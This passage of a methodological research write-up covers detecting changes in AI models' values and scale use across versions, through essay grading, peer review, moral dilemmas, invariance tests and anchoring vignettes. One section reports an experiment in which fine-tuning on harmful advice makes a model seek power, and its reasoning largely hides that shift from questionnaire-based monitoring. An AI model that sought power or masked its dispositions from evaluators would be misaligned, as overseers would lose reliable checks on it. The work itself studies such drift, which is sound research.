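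Sunkavalli asked whether the models respond to quality as human markers do, but did not compare loadings between versions. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of ENEM essays 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the markers overrated, and any second marker would tend to score those lower.

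Sunkavalli therefore used four sets of English essays that two trained people had marked independently, sorting the essays by one person's scores and comparing the models' scores with the other person's. In two sets, all 11 models still marked the better essays relatively harshly. One set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. Models can thus differ from people in the loading as well as the intercept, but how much they differ depends on the essays.

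Most of the error that calibration could remove was a constant offset. Before correction, the models' scores typically differed from the human scores by 191 points. Correcting each model's average, using 100 essays with human scores, reduced the error to 160. Correcting the slope as well reduced it to 154, but that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. When Sunkavalli corrected Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately in this way, the apparent fall of 133 points shrank to about zero on average.

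The comparisons cover models as customers access them through Amazon's hosting service. An update there may change the serving software as well as the weights, and the scores cannot show which change made a version more severe.

### Accept and reject decisions in peer review

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found even larger shifts in peer review. Twenty models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. They rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 62 percent of 183 randomly drawn papers, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 10 percent that high. Ninety-five papers dropped from a 3 or 4 to a 1 or 2, and none moved the other way. The gap was almost the same between two Google models on 60 papers, with Gemini 3.8 Flash giving a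 3 or 4 to 68 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen to 15 percent.

Guo then changed the instructions to see whether they had caused the gap. The last column includes only papers that both versions reviewed, so it can be slightly off from the gap between the other two columns.

| Instructions (up to 24 papers) | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 82% | 12% | 68 |
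| Without the sentence asking for calibrated scores | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| Stating that about 30 percent of papers are accepted | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| With a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 |

Shortening the system prompt, the standing instruction that the software sends before the user's text, lowered the acceptance rate of Opus 4.6 by 25 points but did not change any of Opus 5.5's ratings. The size of the gap between the two versions therefore depended on the prompt, though the gap persisted under every prompt. Telling both versions the real acceptance rate did not close the gap.

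The versions agreed much more on which papers were stronger than on how many to accept. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 correlated at .73, although the models' acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Percentiles from two runs of the same version correlated at .87 or .94 on the main sample, so the update probably changed the ranking somewhat too.

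The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so in practice they used only two points of the four-point scale, and the ratings depended almost entirely on the threshold between those two. Guo estimated each version's threshold by comparing its ratings with the percentiles it gave the papers. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, and Opus 5.5 to papers it placed above about the 52nd. Opus 5.5 also placed the papers lower, with a median percentile of 45, compared with 55 for Opus 4.6. The two Gemini models had nearly the same threshold, at about the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but their median percentile fell from 75 to 56.5.

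A percentile is also a number on a scale, and a version may use the upper part of that scale too freely. Gemini 3.8 Flash's median of 75, for example, looks high for a sample that included papers from every level of human rating. The percentiles therefore don't establish that Opus's threshold partly changed while Gemini's assessment of the papers changed.

### Rating the same critique

To separate reading a paper from rating it, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews by Opus 4.6 and 5.5. Each version then rated both versions' critiques of 79 papers without seeing the papers. The acceptance rate in the original reviews had fallen by 51 points between the versions, and Guo divided this fall as follows:

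| Source of the change | Points |
|---|---|
| The newer version's critiques replace the older ones | −35 |
| The newer version rates the same critiques | +14 |
| The versions' own reviews become less generous relative to their critiques | −30 |

In the last row, Opus 4.6 accepted 65 percent of the papers in its full reviews but only 28 percent when it rated its own critiques, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14 and 7 percent, a difference of 7 points.

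The middle row is the cleanest measure of scale use because the versions rate identical text. The newer version was more lenient there, although its reviews were far harsher. When Guo repeated the test on 22 papers and also showed the raters the paper, the newer version was harsher by 14 points. So even with the material fixed, the direction of the change in scale use differed between the tasks.

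The content of the critiques mattered more. When another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated both sets, the newer critiques again lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points, and by 24 points after a rewrite removed evaluative wording. The rewritten critiques by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 83 and 87 percent of these weaknesses, respectively, to be supported by the papers. Much of the apparent severity therefore came from finding more faults. An analyst with only the ratings could have attributed all of it to a stricter use of the scale.

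### Where the analogy with values stops

In both studies, the versions rate things outside themselves. An update to Opus does not change the quality of the papers, for example. On a value questionnaire, a model rates its own values, such as its concern for security, and these may change with the update.

An update may also change the standards a model applies when rating other people's work. Opus 4.6 commented on novelty in 18 percent of its reviews, compared with 46 to 83 percent for the later Claude models. A version that gives more weight to novelty will score unoriginal papers lower. In the essay equation, this would look like a change in the intercept or loading, although it is more like a change in values than a change in how the version uses the rating scale.

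Researchers also cannot correct a version's security score by subtracting the severity it shows when marking essays. When Sunkavalli replaced the five ENEM competencies with a single overall score, severity on the same essays, in the same language, changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. If severity changes this much between two ways of marking the same essay, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a questionnaire item describing somebody who wants a strong state.

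### The parts of a yes-or-no bias

Moral dilemmas are closer to value questionnaires, because the model reports its own position. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models 20 dilemmas in which one course of action serves the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. Models often gave the same answer to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", although a consistent respondent who says yes to one should say no to the other.

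If a model answers no both times, it may favour the word "no", the option that the prompt lists last, or the act of rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the greater good when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ the probability when "no" expresses it. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Huang measured the bias once with "yes" listed first and once with "no" listed first. Half the sum of the two results is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of its position. The logic is the same as for forward and reverse items. A further test replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant which answer. Any remaining preference for affirming the question is called verdict attachment.

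Huang's estimates for three versions of Claude Sonnet, all with reasoning off, show how the parts can change between versions. Each estimate can range from −1 to +1, and a positive number means a pull toward "yes", the option listed first, or affirming the question, depending on the part.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias with "yes" listed first | −0.91 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
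| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| Part due to the position | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Verdict attachment, with A and B | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.26 |

The first row suggests that the bias had almost disappeared by Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 had a new tendency to affirm the question. Changing the order or the verb in a yes-or-no question cannot reveal this tendency, which was equally strong with the labels 1 and 2 but absent with plus and minus signs. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain because many of its answers were not in a usable format.

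Huang also fitted a model that resembles the one for ordered answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang estimated from graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. The offset m moves the point at which the answer changes, as a threshold does. The width s determines how sharply the answer responds to the stance, so 1/s plays the role of a loading.

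Suppose m is 0.1 and s is 0.2. If the model is undecided on a dilemma (θ = 0), the two probabilities are .62 and .38, a bias of .24. If θ is 0.8, they are .99 and .97, a bias of only .02. Because the same offset has a large effect when the model is undecided and almost none when it has a firm view, a questionnaire in which a model has firm views on most items could miss a change in scale use that affects its answers to the rest. Across Huang's configurations, s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, although the sampling temperature was always 1.

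Verdict attachment and the pull of the word also depend on how the question is worded. For GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 and the pull of the word strengthened from −0.03 to −0.29 when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose".

The models' stances were easier to recover. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and other models classified those decisions, the stances correlated with the graded ratings at a median of .87. This suggests that the answer format is part of the problem. But the correlation reflects how the dilemmas are ordered within one model, so it does not show that equal stance scores mean the same thing in two versions.

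### Changes under the same model name

A model's answers can also change while its name stays the same. Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, with reasoning off and under the same identifier. The effect of option order shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of swapping the verb was −0.273 both times. These measures are related, but not identical, to the word and position parts above. The comparison used only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found a similar reduction in the order effect, of 41 to 48 percent.

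According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind an identifier do not change, but the software around them may. If so, a measurement parameter moved while the checkpoint stayed the same. Monitoring a single summary score can miss a selective change like this one, since a check based on the verb alone would have found perfect stability.

Similar episodes occurred in consumer chat interfaces. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of January, and *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* reports that its ratings changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A researcher who ran the first wave on one of those five days could have mistaken the return to normal for an effect of the update.

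### One set of weights, with reasoning on and off

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrowed two checks from laboratory measurement. In the first, each of 40 configurations answered the same questions twice, so the true difference between its two aligned rates was zero. The measured rates typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

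For the other check, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, making a chosen share of the answers subtly harmful to produce changes of known strength. The comparison model was trained the same way but only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether the model would take resources, access or influence beyond what its task required. Another model classified the replies, and only declining counted as aligned. The table shows how much the share of aligned replies from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before answering, differed from its share after training on correct advice only.

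| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading, percent of its full shift | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |

The internal reading measures how far the model's activations have moved in a direction associated with seeking power. It rose steadily with the share of harmful training answers, and so did the change in the model's answers with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90 percent of the training answers were harmful.

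In the measurement model, the loading depends on whether reasoning is on. With reasoning off, the answers follow the internal reading closely. With reasoning on, they hardly follow it at all up to a dose of 75 percent. This can mislead a researcher in two ways. First, the researcher can miss a change in the weights. If the first checkpoint is the model trained on correct advice and the second is the 75 percent model, their scores are almost the same with reasoning on, although the second model's aligned rate is 30 points lower with reasoning off. Second, the researcher can mistake a change in the default setting for a change in the weights. If the 75 percent model is the checkpoint at both waves but the default changes from reasoning to no reasoning, its aligned rate falls from about 95 to about 57 percent with the same weights.

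At the 75 percent dose, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) hid most of the change, reducing the difference from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with a row of dots reduced it from 23 points to 15, though this effect was less certain. Reasoning reduces the difference partly because it pushes every model's ratings toward the top of the scale, but Kaplan argues that this ceiling cannot explain why a 30-point difference disappeared.

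It is less clear whether reasoning hides a disposition or replaces it. The training answers contained no reasoning, and Kaplan acknowledges that fine-tuning may mainly have changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, so they would match the direct answers in either case and cannot distinguish between the two.

Internal readings can also reflect things other than the trait. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading without making the answers less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. Researchers may therefore need to test an internal reading for invariance before using it to check a questionnaire.

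Settings do not always matter this much. In the study of presidential actions, Opus 5's ratings at two levels of reasoning effort differed by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from −5 to +5, about as much as ratings from two runs at the same level on the same day. But both levels allowed reasoning, while the large effect in Kaplan's experiment came from switching it off. The default can also change without notice. Huang found that Sonnet 4.6's low reasoning setting produced 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August.

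### From scale use to a published value shift

The essay results give a rough idea of how large such shifts could be. The fall of 133 points between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Human ratings of the portrait about safe surroundings have a standard deviation of 1.18, so a shift of the same relative size would be nearly 0.9 points on the six-point scale, more than the 0.74-point rise in security that Han and colleagues found between two versions of Mistral Small. The fall of 19 points between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would correspond to about 0.1 points.

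A change in scale use could therefore produce the whole rise or be far too small to matter. The calculation cannot give a narrower range, because severity did not carry over even between two ways of marking the same essays. Centering would also have removed any uniform part of the change from the Mistral scores.

The other designs have different limitations. Guo could hold the critique fixed and change only the rater, but a researcher can't give one checkpoint's concern for security to another checkpoint to rate. Huang separated stance from several kinds of bias within each version, but didn't test whether the stance scale stayed the same across versions. Kaplan knew exactly what had changed in training, but studied two small models and scored free text instead of ratings. None of them gave a value questionnaire to the versions they studied. To find out how much of the rise for Mistral Small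 came from scale use, a researcher would have to measure both values and scale use in the same two versions, with the same settings.

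## Designing an invariance test for two checkpoints

This section proposes a design for a study of two checkpoints and reports no results. The figures in the examples are invented unless they come from a named source.

The researcher gives the 21-item PVQ to two checkpoints under 200 persona prompts and asks every question five times, which makes 21 × 200 × 2 × 5 = 42,000 answers. Each question starts a new conversation, so no answer can influence another.

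Most values have only two items in this version, too few to test separately. The design therefore treats the six items on security, conformity and tradition as measures of one broader factor, conservation, and groups the other items in a similar way. With six items at two waves, the configural model has 47 degrees of freedom, and the metric and scalar steps each add five. Passing the test would support claims about conservation, but not about security alone. Claims about security alone would require more security items, preferably including some reverse-keyed ones.

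### Personas, repetitions and the retired checkpoint

Both checkpoints should receive identical prompts, so that a difference in latent means cannot come from the personas. This also makes the comparison more precise. If the personas' scores have a standard deviation of 1 at each checkpoint and correlate at .8 across the two, the standard error of the difference between the checkpoints is about 0.04, compared with 0.10 for two separate sets of personas.

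Both checkpoints should run with the same temperature, system prompt and reasoning setting. The researcher should alternate between them over the same days, since a hosted model's answers can change while its name stays the same. The researcher should also ask some questions without a persona, because an update can change a model's default answers without changing the answers it gives under a persona.

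Repeating each question reduces the noise in each persona's score. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) simulated answers that depended on a single factor. The first principal component captured 24 percent of the variance with one run per question, 73 percent with ten runs, and more than 85 percent with thirty.

Five answers from one persona should not be counted as five independent respondents. If they correlate at .8, the 1,000 completed questionnaires from each checkpoint carry about as much information as 238 independent ones. Treating all 1,000 as independent could multiply chi-square by nearly five. An increase of 3 at the scalar step, far below the critical value of 11.07, could then become almost 15. The simplest solution is to average each persona's five answers and analyse 200 personas, although this hides whether a checkpoint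 with an average of 4 always answered 4 or varied between 3 and 5.

The researcher can also check the method by running the whole test on two sets of repetitions from the same checkpoint, where any apparent change must be noise.

Once the developer retires the old checkpoint, the researcher can reanalyse its stored answers but can't ask it anything new. If the item on a strong state fails the scalar test, nobody can find out how the old checkpoint interpreted "a strong state" or repeat the item with reasoning switched off. The researcher therefore has to run the additional checks described below while both checkpoints are available, and should also keep the full replies, prompts, settings and dates. If the weights are open, anyone who has a copy can run the old checkpoint again.

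### Testing individual items

If the metric or scalar test fails, the researcher has to find the items responsible. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents from different groups, here checkpoints, answer it differently despite having the same level of the latent value. Researchers commonly use three tests to detect DIF.

Logistic regression predicts the probability p of a high rating, say 5 or 6, from a matching score S and the checkpoint G, which is 0 for the old one and 1 for the new:

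log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

The matching score stands in for the latent variable. If β₂ is not zero, the new checkpoint rates the item higher or lower at the same matching score, similar to a changed intercept. If β₃ is not zero, the item's rating is more strongly or more weakly related to the score than before, similar to a changed loading. With β₂ at 0.5 and β₃ at zero, a persona that had a 50 percent chance of giving a high rating now has a 62 percent chance. An ordinal version of the regression uses all six answers.

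The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts the personas into groups with similar matching scores and compares the checkpoints within each group. Suppose one group contains 40 personas from each checkpoint, and 30 give a high rating at the new checkpoint but only 20 at the old one. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. The test pools these ratios across groups. It mainly detects shifts that go in the same direction in every group, and it can miss a changed loading.

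Lord's chi-square test uses item response theory, a family of models in which the probability of a high rating is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the latent variable, the discrimination a acts like a loading, and the difficulty b acts like a threshold. The researcher estimates a and b separately for each checkpoint, puts them on one scale and compares them. For the difficulty alone, the statistic is the squared difference in b divided by the sum of the squared standard errors. A difference of 0.5 with standard errors of 0.15 each gives 5.6, above the critical value of 3.84.

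In their usual forms, all three tests assume that the groups contain different respondents. Here the same personas appear in both groups, so the researcher should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole personas, each with its answers at both checkpoints. Testing 21 items at the 5 percent level would produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/21, and flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit.

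### The circularity of choosing anchors

Every DIF test needs a matching score that the update has not distorted, so the researcher has to know which items are stable before testing them for stability. In the earlier four-item example, three items rose by 0.5 and the fourth rose by 1.3, which is 0.8 more than the average of the other three. But each of the first three, compared the same way, appears to have dropped by 0.27, so a large sample would flag all four items.

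King, Murray and colleagues (2004) argue in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* that testing each question against the rest is internally inconsistent, because each question is also part of the standard for testing the others. They add that having experts pick the anchors doesn't solve the problem, because the experts would still need some basis for their choice.

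Two 2026 studies of language models show how researchers deal with this. In both, the respondents are models and the groups are languages, so asking a question in translation corresponds to asking it of a new checkpoint.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models on two benchmarks. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors, then compared the remaining items with their English versions.

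| Benchmark | Items with significant DIF | Range across languages | Mean shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics, 11 languages) | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge, 7 languages) | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

Difficulty is measured in logits. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed a model's chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on an item whose difficulty matched its ability. The percentages of items that shifted exclude the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. If none of the MGSM anchors had shifted, the rate for all 250 items would be about 36 percent.

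Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty, because discrimination was too unstable to supply any anchors. When two random halves of the models answered in the same language, their rankings of the MGSM items by discrimination correlated at about .61. Between two languages, the correlation was only about .10, so noise alone does not explain the instability. Some of the apparent shifts in difficulty could therefore come from changed discrimination, which is the same reason researchers test loadings before intercepts.

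The safety study by Zhang and colleagues put 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of 16 models, ten times each. Their model translates directly to an update. For persona j and item i at the new checkpoint, it becomes

P(high rating) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼ) − (βᵢ + γ + τᵢ)])

θⱼ is the persona's level at the old checkpoint and δⱼ the real change in it. αᵢ is the item's discrimination, βᵢ its old difficulty, γ a shift common to all items and τᵢ the item's own shift, which is the DIF. Adding the same number to γ and to every δⱼ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model has the same blind spot as the scalar test for a shift common to all items.

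To choose anchors, Zhang and colleagues dropped requests that nearly all or almost none of the answers handled safely, then took the 40 with the lowest average Lord's chi-square. The other two tests only partly supported this choice. In the logistic regression, the anchors had a median chi-square of 20.0, compared with 51.8 for the other candidates, but the typical anchor still showed a change in discrimination in three of the nine non-English languages. The Mantel–Haenszel test produced no result for about a third of the comparisons because some groups had too few answers.

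They also simulated data in which they knew which requests had shifted. The table shows how many of the 40 chosen anchors had shifted.

| Requests that shift | Shifts in both directions | All shifts in one direction | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 24% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 50% |

The method worked well even when half of the requests had shifted, as long as the shifts went both ways. When half had shifted in the same direction, it did worse than choosing at random. An update that makes a checkpoint rate many items higher would resemble the second case, so statistical selection can fail after such an update.

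The two-checkpoint study should therefore not depend on one set of anchors. Six conservation items form 15 possible pairs, and the researcher can estimate the latent change with each pair as anchors. If the estimates run from 0.4 to 0.6, the choice of anchors hardly matters, but if they run from −0.2 to 1.3, the researcher cannot tell from the answers alone how much conservation changed.

### Checking how a checkpoint reads an item

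The researcher also has to explain why an item was flagged. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in item shifts, but when they read the most extreme cases, they found six serious mistranslations. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Two checkpoints receive identical text, so the researcher has to look for differences in how they interpret it.

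Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgement, and mapping the judgement to the answer scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) takes this scheme from work by Tourangeau and colleagues. A language model may or may not go through such steps, but the scheme helps to show what each check can detect. Paraphrasing and sorting test the first step, while anchoring vignettes, described below, test the last.

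For the first check, the researcher rewrites every item in five ways. With one repetition each, this adds another 42,000 answers. If scores rise after the update only for the original wording, the checkpoint has probably come to respond differently to that wording. If they rise for all the versions, that explanation becomes less likely. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases for each item of the World Values Survey and found that answers could depend on whether "God" was capitalised or "organisation" was spelled with an s. Models also chose some answer labels, such as "somewhat important", more often than others with nearly the same meaning. The study combined the paraphrases into one result per item, but a test of whether the update changed how the model reads an item needs a separate result for each paraphrase.

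This check assumes that the paraphrases mean the same thing. It also misses a change in the concept itself. For example, if the new checkpoint interprets every mention of safety as including the safety of its own outputs, its responses to all the paraphrases will shift together.

Sorting items by meaning can catch some of these changes. The researcher shows each checkpoint an item with the definition of a value and asks whether the item measures that value. With 21 items and ten values, this takes 210 questions per checkpoint. If the old checkpoint assigned the item about a strong state to security and the new one assigns it to power, the new checkpoint probably interprets the item differently. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* put such questions to seven models. Their F1 scores for the 21-item PVQ averaged .72 and ranged from .49 to .87, where 1 is perfect.

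Sorting assumes that a checkpoint interprets an item the same way when classifying it as when answering it. The model's training data may also have included the questionnaire and its scoring key. Identical sorting is weaker evidence of invariance than different sorting is of non-invariance, since two checkpoints can both label an item "security" and still use the word in different senses.

### Anchoring vignettes

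King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes to measure how people use an answer scale. Respondents rate themselves and then several fictional people on the same scale. Everyone rates the same fictional people, so differences in those ratings should come from how respondents use the scale.

In an example from King and colleagues, people in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican ones, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office. The respondents also read vignettes about five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water, and rated how much say each of them had. One of the five could not vote, believed that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues expressed each self-rating by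 its position among the respondent's vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

For the PVQ item on safe surroundings, one vignette could describe Ana, who turned down a better job because the office was in a rough area, and another Ben, who walks home alone at night and rarely locks the door. The checkpoint rates how much the person in the portrait resembles Ana and Ben, using the same six answers. With averaged ratings, the position of the checkpoint's own rating y between the low vignette z₁ and the high vignette z₂ is

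(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

| | Own rating | Ben | Ana | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.67 |
| Second, if it rates everything higher | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Second, if security matters more | 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.83 |

Vignettes can therefore separate the two explanations even when all the items shift together. Five vignettes for one item, with the same personas and repetitions, add 10,000 answers. King and colleagues' statistical model lets survey researchers save money by including vignettes in only some waves. That would not work after an update, because vignettes given to only one checkpoint cannot show whether the other uses the scale differently.

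The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that a respondent uses the scale in the same way for itself and for the people in the vignettes. A developer might violate this assumption by training a model to be cautious about describing itself but not about describing others. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents see the same level of the quality being measured in each vignette. If the new checkpoint no longer regards locking doors as relevant to security, its rating of Ben will change even though its use of the scale has not.

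Both assumptions often fail among people. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested them on adults over 50 in eight African and Asian countries and found violations of both between countries. The assumptions can also conflict. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, one of the first studies to use vignettes to look for response shift over time, reports that detailed descriptions help respondents understand a vignette in the same way but can make it harder for them to identify with the person described. Because of the difficulties, the paper questions how reliable vignettes are for detecting response shift.

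*Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues) tested response consistency by asking people to describe and rate their own health, and later showing them vignettes that were in fact their own descriptions. Personas make a similar test easy, because the checkpoint can answer an item as a described person and then rate the same person as an observer. If the two ratings differ by half a point at the old checkpoint and by a full point at the new one, the vignettes cannot correct the comparison between checkpoints.

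A changed vignette rating may also reflect changed values. Sébille and colleagues classify a change in patients' vignette ratings as reprioritization, a change in what matters to the patients, whereas King and colleagues attribute differences in vignette ratings to how people use the scale. The wording of the question can reduce this ambiguity. A rating of how much Ana cares about safety should depend less on the rater's values than a rating of how good her life is.

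### Refusals as missing answers

In the safety study, only 0.7 percent of the responses were invalid or missing, and Zhang and colleagues treated them as missing at random, meaning that, given the observed data, whether an answer is missing does not depend on what it would have been. That assumption isn't safe for value questionnaires, because a checkpoint may decline to rate a strong state mainly when answering as personas who would have rated it high.

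In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes, five times each in Chinese and English. Even after retries, 13.3 percent of the items had no valid answer. Related models can differ widely, since the rate was 1.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate also varied by topic. It reached 26.7 percent for loyalty but stayed below 3.4 percent for dominance. Shao and colleagues conclude that the missing answers are not random and keep them as data.

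Refusals can change an item's mean even when the underlying ratings stay the same. Suppose half of the personas would rate an item 5 and the other half 3, for a mean of 4.0. If the new checkpoint refuses 40 percent of the time when the rating would be 5, but never when it would be 3, the mean of the remaining ratings is 3.75.

The researcher should report refusals for each item and checkpoint, and can run the DIF tests with refusal as the outcome. Shared personas also provide evidence about the missing ratings. If the personas that refuse at the new checkpoint gave unusually high ratings at the old one, their missing ratings would probably have been high too. A factor model can use this information to estimate the latent means, but the researcher still has to assume that nothing else about the missing ratings influenced the refusals.

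Replacing every missing answer with 1, and then with 6, gives lower and upper limits on the mean without that assumption. If a tenth of the answers are missing, the limits are half a point apart. That is as large as the rise in the original security example, so even a modest refusal rate can leave the direction of a change uncertain.

### The size of a difference

With 200 personas, the test could miss shifts that matter, while a very large sample would make even trivial shifts significant. An effect size separates the size of a shift from the certainty that it exists. One such index, dMACS, which the psychologists Nye and Drasgow introduced in 2011, compares the answers that the two sets of parameters predict for the same latent values. In the one-factor model, with Δα and Δλ for the changes in the intercept and loading,

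dMACS = √[(Δα + Δλκ)² + Δλ²φ] / SD

κ and φ are the latent mean and variance at the new checkpoint, and SD is the pooled standard deviation of the item's ratings. With the human standard deviation of 1.18 for the item on safe surroundings, an intercept shift of 0.03 gives a dMACS of 0.03, and a shift of half a point gives 0.42. If the loading instead rises from 0.8 to 1.3, with a latent mean and variance of 1, the index is 0.60. The average rating again rises by half a point, but dMACS also counts the larger differences among personas with very high or low latent values.

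dMACS has no sign, so two items that shift in opposite directions both look affected even if their shifts cancel out in the scale mean. The researcher should also report how many points the shifts add to or subtract from that mean, and decide before collecting data how large an effect would matter. Like the DIF tests, dMACS depends on the choice of anchors.

### What the researcher may report

The table assumes that each earlier step has passed.

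| Step | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items form the same factors at both checkpoints | Ratings of individual items, without comparing factors |
| Metric | Changes in latent variances and in the relations between values | Which loadings changed, and comparisons within each checkpoint |
| Scalar | The change in latent means, unless all the items may have shifted together | A change in latent means based on anchors, with its range across anchor choices |
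| Strict | The change in average ratings as well | Latent means only |
| Vignettes | A general change in scale use is an unlikely explanation, if both vignette assumptions hold | An adjusted change, or none if the assumptions are doubtful |

If the invariance test fails, researchers cannot use the scores to measure a change in values between the checkpoints without further assumptions, though the values may still have changed. Each result applies only to the personas, prompts and settings in the study.

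### Questionnaire scores and conduct

Even a questionnaire that passes every test may not predict what a model does. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gave the PVQ to eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, and also scored the models' values from the probabilities they gave to the 520 replies from *Value Portrait*.

| Profiles compared | Average rank correlation |
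|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item PVQ | .74 |
| 40-item PVQ and reply probabilities | .31 |
| 21-item PVQ and reply probabilities | .28 |

The gap might arise because the probabilities are a poor measure. Replies linked to the same value received no more similar probabilities than replies grouped at random, and a noisy measure cannot correlate strongly with anything. The replies themselves do not explain the gap, since people's PVQ answers predicted which replies they identified with.

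Four comparisons of a base model with its instruction-tuned version are the closest evidence on how an update affects both measures, and they make noise a less convincing explanation. Instruction tuning changed the reply profiles in broadly similar ways across the four pairs, with an average similarity of .78 on a scale from −1 to 1, which pure noise would not produce. But within each pair, the changes in the reply profile did not match those in the PVQ profile, with an average similarity of −.10. Questionnaire scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 cases, while the corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five.

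The two-checkpoint design relies on personas, which had the same problem. When the models answered the 40-item PVQ as, for example, an older person or a left-wing one, their values shifted much as values differ between groups in the European Social Survey, with an average similarity of .60. The average similarity for the reply probabilities was −.03. A researcher could therefore establish scalar invariance across 200 personas, find that conservation had risen, and still not know whether the new checkpoint would give more cautious advice.

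The probabilities are for fixed replies that other models or people may have written, so they don't fully measure conduct either. To report a change in behaviour, the researcher has to observe behaviour at both checkpoints. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) pairs questionnaires with tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. For the value of security, the researcher could add tasks in which safety conflicts with another goal, and run them before the old checkpoint becomes unavailable.
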